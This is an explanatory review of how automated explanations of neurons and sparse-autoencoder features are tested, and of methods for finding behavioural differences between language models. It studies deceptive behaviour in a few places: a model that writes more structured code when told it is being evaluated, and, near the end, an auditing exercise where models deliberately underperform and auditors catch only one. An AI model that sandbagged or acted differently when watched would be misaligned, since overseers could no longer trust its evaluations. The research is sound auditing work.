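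These results are much better than those from 2023, but each test is easiest for the behaviour that Tigges and colleagues expected to explain well. The 95% comes from comparisons with random text, which let broad explanations pass. Writing a text that produces a record activation doesn't require explaining weaker activations. The simulation result is more impressive because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron inside the model, though mainly at high activations.

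How much this matters depends on what weak activations do. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by just 2.9%. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that the very highest activations account for a small part of a vision neuron's effect. Both findings can be true because the few passages at the top of a ranked list are a much smaller group than the strongest 7.8%.

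inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold. This doesn't make any one neuron harder to explain, but it means that explaining a large model's behaviour on one token takes many more explanations.

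Another argument for neurons is based on their outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's internal vector. One neuron in a Llama model activates on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Some neurons that do badly on detection may therefore have a simple explanation that detection cannot test. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

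In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

Training an SAE again can also produce different features, a problem that neurons avoid. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked an SAE's features by how much removing each one harmed GPT-2. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data. The main cause was one dominant direction in the model's activations, which each SAE rebuilt from different features. When they handled that direction separately, 73% to 99.5% of the top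 50 features had a match in the affected models, so the problem is partly fixable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons and SAE features give about equally sparse results when researchers trace which parts of a model produce a given output.

These results make neurons worth explaining again, but they don't show that neurons are easier to explain than SAE features. Paulo and colleagues compared the two on the same tests, and SAE features did clearly better. But their proposer was a 2024 model that described only inputs, and they acknowledged that the choice of inactive passages needed more work. A fair comparison today would use the same current agent for both, sample from the full activation range, include near misses, and also test the effects on outputs.

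## When does a high score say little about a feature's explanation?

The tests in the last section usually contain similar numbers of active and inactive passages, but in ordinary text nearly every passage is inactive. Suppose an annotator using an explanation accepts 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. In a test with 100 passages of each kind, it accepts 90 active passages and 5 inactive ones, so its precision is about 95%. Now suppose the feature is active on one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the annotator accepts 90 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so its precision is under 2%.

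In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of active passages,

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Share of passages that are active | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.77 | 0.925 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.26 | 0.925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.03 | 0.925 |

The 4,995 false matches can occur because the explanation is too broad and really does fit those passages, or because the annotator misread them. Someone has to read a sample of the passages to find out which.

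A small test can't rule out the problem. If an annotator makes no mistakes on 100 inactive passages, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean a precision of about 3% for a feature this rare. For precision to be at least one half, the false-positive rate must be below 0.09%, and showing that would take about 3,300 inactive passages with no false matches.

### Measures that miss broad explanations

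Some measures hardly fall when an explanation becomes too broad, even on a natural sample. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures by changing correct labels in two ways. One test removed half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow, and the other doubled their number by adding wrong ones, as if it were too broad. A usable measure should fall in both tests. The table shows how the measures respond to both changes for a feature that is active on one passage in a thousand.

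| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy barely changes in the last column because the wrong labels are spread over the inactive passages, which outnumber the active ones 999 to 1. On real units from vision and language models, adding wrong labels lowered F1 by more than 0.001 in 99.8% of cases, but lowered balanced accuracy by that much in only 54% and AUC in 59%. F1 and correlation were among the five measures that passed both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most failures to rare activation. When they simulated units active on more than a tenth of inputs, every measure except recall could detect the added labels.

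Switching to F1 doesn't help if the sample is still balanced, as the first table shows. Correlation also failed when half of the test inputs were the ones with the strongest activations, as in most simulation tests.

Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be good. The researchers also tested how well each measure ranks correct explanations above wrong ones for units with known functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80, but correlation averaged only 0.66 on the mixed sample of strongest and random inputs. The choice of sample mattered more in this test than the choice between F1 and balanced accuracy.

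A wrong explanation can get a high score if it is tested on too few passages. For the explanations it published of GPT-2 neurons, OpenAI computed each simulation score from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the five random passages have only a 0.5% chance of including it, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about "2001".

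*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* built test sentences from the explanations of 300 neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The researchers also collected text that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether the activating words fit the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

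This is good evidence that the explanations were often too broad. The low recall is harder to interpret because the researchers counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had written the explanations to fit strong activations.

### Test items that reveal the answer

Even with a good measure and a sensible sample, a high score can be weak evidence for an explanation if the test items contain clues to their answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found such clues in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, which check whether marked tokens fit an explanation.

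Neuronpedia cuts its active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, so the marks nearly always include the centre. Inactive passages have no activations to mark, so the software marks random positions instead. But it restarts the random number generator from the same point for each passage, so all of a feature's inactive passages have the same marked positions, which almost never include the centre.

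Someone who has never seen the explanation can therefore score well by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838.

The number of marks can also help a scorer tell active passages from inactive ones. Inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, because the software marks only the stronger active tokens in active passages but counts all active tokens when deciding how many marks an inactive passage gets. A rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969.

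Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the tests. The main uncertainty is where the marks fell in inactive passages. If the software had drawn new random positions for every passage, the centre rule would have scored 0.880, because 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the centre about 21% of the time and the rule would wrongly accept those passages. The rule would then have beaten the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The 0.969 is more certain because it doesn't depend on these positions.

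### How much can the marks reveal?

There is a limit on how well any rule can do if it uses only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on active passages and the marks on inactive ones. Any condition on the marks, such as "the centre is marked" or "there are at most two marks", is met by some share of the active passages and some share of the inactive ones. TV is the largest value of the active share minus the inactive share across all possible conditions.

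If a rule accepts a share *a* of the active passages and a share *b* of the inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is ½(*a* + 1 − *b*), or ½(1 + (*a* − *b*)). Because the rule depends only on the marks, *a* − *b* can't be larger than TV, so balanced accuracy can't be larger than ½(1 + TV).

For example, suppose 50% of a feature's active passages have one mark, 30% have two and 20% have three, while 40% of its inactive passages have three marks and 60% have four. The condition "at most two marks" is true of 80% of the active passages and none of the inactive ones. No other condition on the number of marks does better, so TV is 0.8 and the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.9. If the marks had the same distribution in both groups, TV would be 0 and every condition would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

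The bound doesn't apply to annotators that also read the text, and they may score higher. In practice, the bound is useful for designing tests. Chen proposes giving each inactive passage the mark positions of a randomly chosen active passage for the same feature, so that the positions have the same distribution in both groups. The proof shows that this removes the clue, but Chen hasn't yet built such a test.

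Changing how passages are cropped may only move the clue that gives away the answer. EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, doesn't centre passages on the feature's peak activation by default. But it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in inactive passages, and marks that token in only 4.3% of active ones. Answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked, without using the explanation, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Delphi also reused random choices, which let the proposer read 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

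Detection avoids these clues because it has no marks, but simulation data can contain others. OpenAI's files list the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of those five passages and none elsewhere. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 can't have used this order because it never had access to it, and Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data. Still, the result shows that a simulator can score fairly well by recognising active passages, without identifying the right tokens in them.

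### Did the clues change any results?

The language models showed little sign of using the centre rule. If they had simply followed it, they would have scored close to 0.979. For the first 50 features, Chen also found 16 items per model where the rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were active passages with the centre unmarked, and the three models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive passages with the centre marked, which every model rejected. Sixteen items are too few to rule out occasional use of the rule.

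The models may have used the number of marks, but the evidence for this is less clear. They tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this could be because the models and the rule both do better on features that activate on only one or two tokens.

Chen also tested whether centred passages change which features seem well explained. For 49 features, Chen scored simulations on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on passages cut from web text at random positions. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. The two resulting rankings of features had a correlation of 0.73. The centred ranking had a lower correlation, 0.51, with a ranking by how well the centre position alone predicted each feature. By Chen's preset criterion, these results did not show that the position clue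 reorders features. But the test could easily have missed a partial reordering, because on artificial rankings the criterion first detected harm when the clue made up 60% of the mixture.

Jev's average score fell from 0.48 on the centred passages to 0.33 on the natural ones. This may be partly because the natural passages are longer (64 tokens instead of 17) and contain a larger share of inactive text.

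Jev's score of 0.33 is still good evidence that it used the explanations. When Chen gave it explanations of other features, its score on the same natural passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013. The best rule based on one fixed position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with the wrong ones. However, about half of these passages contained an activation, so the experiment doesn't measure precision at the features' true frequency.

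Shuffling explanations can underestimate how well an annotator could score without them. Chen trained a small model on centred passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features it scored 0.526 with the features' own explanations and about a third of that with shuffled ones. But the same kind of model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of the original score. A wrong explanation can make a model's answers worse than they would be with none, so a shuffled control doesn't replace a search for rules that score well without explanations.

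### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

An explanation can also be correct without telling us anything about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. They compared trained Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version replaced every parameter with random noise of the same average size and spread. Another kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomised everything else. A third was the original model before training.

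The researchers scored 100 features per SAE. In the larger models, features from the random versions had fuzzing scores similar to features from the trained model. As a further control, the researchers ran the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. Those scores were close to chance, so the test was not giving everything a high score.

This is probably because a random network still receives the same vector each time a given word occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "papers" or "tasks" in a model that can't use either word in a sentence, and an explanation such as "the word 'papers'" may describe that feature perfectly.

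Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and those that responded to many usually had low scores. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still scored well. The average fuzzing score doesn't capture this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models. The study is evidence against using average scores to show that an SAE has found learned concepts. It doesn't show that the individual explanations are wrong, or that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

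### Explanations that depend on the corpus

Testing an explanation on held-out passages from the same corpus protects against coincidences in the proposer's sample, but not against peculiarities of the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

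The researchers repeated this with four datasets. Annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and 14% of the random lists. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Lists for random directions in BERT's internal space had patterns about as often as the neurons' lists, at 82%.

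Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences, with similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, but another dataset will have a different group there. Testing on more Quora questions would still have supported the explanation that neuron 221 responds to songs. A consistent pattern in one corpus is evidence for a claim about that corpus, but a broader claim needs tests on other corpora.

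That study examined BERT's final layer with one vector per sentence, so its numbers may not carry over to SAE features. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that scores for SAE features can also be unstable. The researchers scored features from two language models on text from four corpora. Average detection scores for the smaller model stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the corpora. But when the researchers randomly drew new activating passages from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random selections would, and simulation scores had the same problem.

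Rewording the explanations alone also changed fuzzing scores a lot. For each test, the choices of corpus, passages, proposer and wording together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. This makes it risky to compare SAEs using scores from different papers, or to pick out a few features because they scored highest once. Chen's rankings were more stable, so the size of the problem probably depends on the annotator and the passages.

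### Good explanations of features with little effect

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested whether a neuron's explanation identifies what the model uses the neuron for. Suppose GPT-2 reads "The year after 2023 is" and correctly predicts 2024. The researchers run the model again, but replace some neurons' activations with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should now predict 2001.

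They chose neurons for this swap in three ways: at random, by OpenAI's explanations, or by measuring which neurons activate on the relevant words. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output about as often as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen by measured activations changed it much more often. So the model did use neurons that activate on the relevant words, but the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons those were. The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron was enough, so the test gives little information about any one explanation.

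More recent evidence from SAEs also suggests that explanation scores are a weak guide to causal effects. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's average explanation score with how well its features steered the model towards a concept. The rank correlation was 0.30, meaning that the SAE with the higher explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When Wang and colleagues used only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation was close to zero.

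### A protocol for testing an explanation

The following protocol combines these checks. As an example, it tests the explanation "the word 'stop'" for the last section's feature, which activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

1. **Sample natural text.** Have the annotator label 10,000 random passages that the proposer has not read, cut at random positions. At the frequencies assumed in the last section, about 20 will contain "stop", but probably only one will activate the feature, so the low precision is obvious. At the 2024 prices Paulo and colleagues reported for detection, this costs about 60 cents per feature, which is affordable for a few hundred features but not for millions. To measure recall, add 200 active passages from the whole range of activations. An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), included a simpler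 version of this check by recomputing simulation scores on random text alone.

2. **Compute activations the way the model normally runs.** Many models expect a special marker at the start of every text. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values. Adding it raised this to 0.98.

3. **Add near misses.** Measure the activations on passages such as "We stop at noon", and report these results separately. Generated passages have a weakness. If a researcher treats only the passages written for "stop" as positive and all other text as negative, some of the negatives will also contain "stop". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated text to measure precision and ordinary text to measure recall.

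4. **Shuffle the explanations.** Run the same annotator on the same passages with explanations of other features. Include some explanations of similar features, since an unrelated one may be too easy to reject.

5. **Find the best explanation-free rule.** Try rules based on token position, the number of marks, passage length and the order of the items. Choose the best rule on half of the items and score it on the other half. If this rule scores as well as the annotator, the annotator's score is not evidence for the explanation. For fuzzing, give inactive passages the same distribution of marks as active ones.

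6. **Repeat the test on new text.** Use a second draw from the same corpus and at least one different corpus. A drop on the second draw suggests that the score is noisy. A drop on a different corpus could also mean that the feature behaves differently there, so check the activations before rejecting the explanation.

7. **Train the same kind of SAE on a randomised model.** This control is necessary only for claims about what the model has learned. Compare the scores and the number of different tokens that features respond to, since Heap and colleagues found a difference in the second even when the first were similar. To claim that "stop" features reflect learned grammar, for example, a researcher would need to show that the trained model has features for "stop" after "don't" and "won't", while the random one has only features for the word itself.

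## Can the method show how two language models differ?

A feature's explanation covers one small part of one model, but a company about to replace its chatbot with a newer version wants to know how the answers will change overall. Benchmarks only measure changes that someone thought to test for. To look for unexpected ones, researchers give both models the same prompts and use one model's answers as the target set and the other's as the comparison set. They then propose and test hypotheses as they would for other texts, using held-out prompts for the test.

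Both models have to answer the same prompts. If one model's answers came from conversations with programmers and the other's from conversations with students, the hypotheses would mostly describe the users. Using the same prompts also means the annotator can compare two answers to the same question.

A useful hypothesis describes a pattern rather than a single answer. Madras and colleagues distinguish failure modes from failure cases. One recipe without an allergy warning is a failure case, but "leaves out allergy warnings" is a failure mode because it predicts that recipes the model hasn't written yet will lack them too.

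### VibeCheck

People who use several chatbots can often tell which one wrote an answer. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) tried to find the traits that identify a model. They call such a trait a vibe and write it as a scale, for example from formal to friendly.

GPT-4o reads both models' answers to five prompts at a time and lists the scales on which the answers differ. The system keeps the most frequent scales. Two cheaper models then judge new pairs of answers on each scale. A pair gets 1 if model A ranks higher, −1 if model B does, and 0 if they are equal or the scale doesn't apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score is set to 0 if its verdict depends on the order. The average score over all prompts is the net difference between the models on that scale.

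The method keeps a vibe if the two judges agree at least weakly and the net difference is at least 0.05. A classifier then uses the remaining vibes to predict which model wrote which answer. As in HypoGeniC, the pairs it gets wrong go back to the proposer, which looks for scales missing from the current list.

Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Llama was more popular there than its benchmark results suggested. VibeCheck found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Using the top ten vibes, it could identify Llama's answer in 80% of held-out pairs, up from 69% before the extra rounds. Using a ready-made list of ten common scales instead gave 72%.

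The vibes were much worse at predicting the votes, with 61% accuracy, the same as the ready-made list. The extra rounds therefore found differences that help to recognise Llama but explain little more about why people liked it. On image captions by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, VibeCheck identified the model 99% of the time and predicted preferences 89% of the time. But those preferences came from language models, so the 89% isn't comparable with the 61%.

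Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study, in which 200 annotators read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans. That study produced a list of ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them but missed two: GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts, and it sticks to the literal question while people digress. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o, as the proposer, is bad at noticing the weaknesses of GPT models. They also warn that the judges are often wrong and that a second run can produce different vibes.

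### Features from a reader model

A proposer that reads five prompts at a time can miss rare differences, as it can with airline reviews. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead feed every answer to a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 SAE features activate anywhere in it. The reader needs only the text of the answers, so the method works on models whose internals are secret. For each feature, the researchers calculate the difference between the two models in the share of answers that activate it. A language model rewrites the descriptions of the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checks each hypothesis on every answer.

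On the same 1,000 prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket until then. In another comparison, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated made its answers to coding tasks more structured, by 19 points.

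Jiang and colleagues tested these hypotheses on the same answers used to generate them, which can exaggerate differences. But with 1,000 answers per model, the largest of 61,500 random differences would be at most about 10 points, so chance can't explain the results for Grok-4.

The researchers also looked for features that became more common over five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Newer models discussed trade-offs more often, and the models began offering personalised follow-ups with GPT-4.1. When the researchers paired features of prompts with features of answers, they found signs that newer models give objects more personality in role-play. They tested this with 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 gave the objects personality nearly every time.

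The same features can reveal a habit in training data before anyone notices it in a model. In the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, Jiang and colleagues found that answers to maths problems often contained "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu 3 new prompts that varied one property at a time, and found that the model had learned the phrase. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it, even in some coding tasks.

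In these experiments, the SAE method found larger average differences than two methods based on prompting, which cost two to eight times as much. It saves the most when researchers compare many models, because they can reuse each answer's features.

### Prompting and SAEs compared

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests a stronger prompting method. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The system clusters these differences after replacing the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" land in the same cluster. A language model summarises each cluster as one hypothesis, which names the model that most of the differences pointed to. The system drops a cluster if neither model accounts for at least 65% of its differences.

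The researchers also changed the SAE method so that the reader model sees the prompt. "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

For testing, a judge compares the two answers to each of 500 held-out prompts without knowing which model the hypothesis names. It picks one answer or neither. The researchers report two numbers:

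frequency = share of prompts where the judge picks an answer

accuracy = share of those picks that match the hypothesis

The judge makes a correct pick on a share frequency × accuracy of all prompts and a wrong one on a share frequency × (1 − accuracy). Subtracting gives the net difference, the same quantity that VibeCheck uses:

net difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Very different hypotheses can have the same net difference. A hypothesis with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100% has a net difference of 3.4%. So does one with a frequency of 34% and an accuracy of 55%, because 34% × (0.55 − 0.45) = 3.4%. On 500 prompts, the first hypothesis is right on all 17 prompts where it applies, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 tries. The second is right on about 94 of 170, which would happen by chance about one time in ten.

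The 3.4% and 100% are real results for the hypothesis that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. VibeCheck would have discarded this hypothesis under its threshold of 0.05, although it was probably the most important finding in the comparison.

Kempf and colleagues compared three pairs of models. In the first pair, one model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on the risky financial advice. In the second, one model was a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview.

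| Changed model | Method | Hypothesis about its answers | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky advice | Prompting | Harmful or unethical advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen, risky advice | SAE | Potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 17.2% | 96.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen, risky advice | Prompting | Much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0% |
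| Gemma, user's gender | Prompting | Much shorter answers | 83.0% | 97.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemma, user's gender | SAE | Repetitive or nonsensical text | 7.0% | 88.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini preview | Prompting | Tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6% |
| Gemini preview | SAE | Pipe and hyphen characters that form tables | 9.2% | 95.7% | 8.4% |

Both methods revealed the harmful advice. Only prompting revealed that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method revealed Gemma's assumption about gender, but they did turn up real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and repetition.

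For Gemini, the researchers could check the judge by counting the answers that contained tables. The share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, roughly in line with the hypothesis about tables. The differences between the two Gemini versions were generally harder to predict, with an average accuracy of 63% for prompting and 72% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for the fine-tuned models.

Overall, the two methods' hypotheses were about equal in frequency, accuracy and how interesting three language models rated them. They differed mainly in wording, with the SAE method's hypotheses often describing characters and the prompting method's describing behaviour. These results are less favourable to SAEs than Jiang and colleagues' results, probably because the prompting method was better and the scores were different. Neither study measured how many real differences each method missed.

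### Side effects of changing a model

Pope and colleagues designed their method for the narrower job of checking what else changes when someone modifies a model for a particular purpose. They group prompts on similar subjects into contexts. For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one hypothesis. A cheaper model then rates held-out answers blind.

A Mann-Whitney test checks whether the ratings tend to be higher for one model's answers than for the other's. It uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether the annotator is generous or strict. The test is closely related to AUC. For a hypothesis that doesn't distinguish the models, AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3*N*), where *N* is the total number of ratings. The standard error is 0.065 for 80 ratings and 0.029 for 400. The researchers then control the false discovery rate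 at 5%.

The researchers first planted differences between models. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the same prompts, but one was also instructed to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as believing in Hinduism or wanting power. They ran each of 36 such personas four times. In each run, they ignored the context about the planted trait itself, which left 35 others. Nearly all of these contexts produced a hypothesis that passed the test. The hypotheses also worked on other contexts, with an average AUC of 0.88.

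A hypothesis can pass the test without naming the right persona, so a language model judged separately whether each one did. At least one hypothesis named the persona in every run, but this is weak evidence, because a judge that wrongly accepted just 5% of hypotheses would find at least one false match among 35 in 83% of runs. The average is more informative. Hypotheses from 65% of the contexts named the persona, ranging from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, the judge agreed with two of the authors about as often as those two agreed with each other.

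Pope and colleagues then examined three real modifications. Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning text linked to the model DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its parameters directly. Unlearning fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Statements about personality and values | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences | Questions about misconceptions | Average AUC of those that passed |
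|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Unlearning | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 to 0.59 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently and described itself more often as an AI without goals of its own. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of DeepSeek's training on human feedback carried over along with the reasoning.

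Knowledge editing had a stranger effect. One of the ten new "facts" was that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard test that compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" found almost no change, which is a good reason to let models write full answers.

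The unlearned model often left sentences incomplete or filled them with wrong facts. On the statements about personality, no hypothesis passed, even though each had 400 ratings, compared with 120 for the distilled model. This suggests the method doesn't report differences that aren't there. But with 135 hypotheses and 400 ratings each, a single hypothesis needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass on its own, so the method could have missed a small change in personality.

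A hypothesis that passes may still be partly wrong. GPT-5 tends to put several differences into one hypothesis, and the annotator can succeed by using only one of them. If a hypothesis described a model's responses as shorter and less honest, it could pass on length alone. Pope and colleagues have a language model sort the surviving hypotheses into themes, but they don't test the themes. One theme is that the edited model is more willing to justify harm, which would be worrying if true and needs its own test.

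The number of differences found also depends on the annotator. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with the original annotator, but only 14 and 17 with two others. But all three annotators found the most differences for distillation and the fewest for unlearning.

### Why planted personas may be easier to find

The highest average AUC for a real modification was 0.74, compared with 0.94 for the planted personas. The most obvious reason is that every prompt included the persona instruction, so it could affect every answer, while a real side effect may appear only on certain subjects. Pope and colleagues also picked the 36 personas from 135 because they show up clearly in free text. And the prompts asked about opinions, values and interests, where a persona is most likely to show.

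The personas that were hardest to recover support this explanation. Gemini seems to have rarely argued against LGBTQ rights even when assigned that persona, which left little to find. It played an atheist or a supporter of gun rights mainly when the prompts raised a relevant subject, and fewer than half of the contexts recovered these two personas. Real side effects could be hard to find for the same reason. Prompts about a persona that Gemini barely played could still help identify others. Statements against LGBTQ rights exposed 87% of the other personas because they provoked such different reactions.

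Fine-tuned models may also be too easy a test. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument from earlier work that models trained on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Mixing ordinary text into the training data makes the subject harder to find, and the earlier work's method did worse on models trained this way.

However, the researchers who fine-tuned Gemma had also planted its assumption about gender, and both methods missed it. Whether the methods find a behaviour seems to depend more on how often it appears in the answers than on whether someone planted it.

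### Differences that the answers don't show

Kempf and colleagues investigated why they had missed the assumption. The fine-tuning had worked, since the fine-tuned model did assume a female user when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out an assumption about gender. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and each model assumed a female user in less than 7% of its answers. At that rate, answering each of the 1,000 prompts once would produce about four such answers. The original model made the assumption at least as often as the fine-tuned one, so there was no difference to find on these prompts. The result was the same for 513 suitable prompts chosen from nearly 20,000.

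The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female user.

Choosing better prompts can help if the analyst has some idea of what to look for. Adding more prompts raises the chance of finding a difference only slowly. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a behaviour, a test on 500 prompts has a 61% chance of missing it. A model may also hide what it can do. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors had to determine which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The auditors classified only one model correctly.

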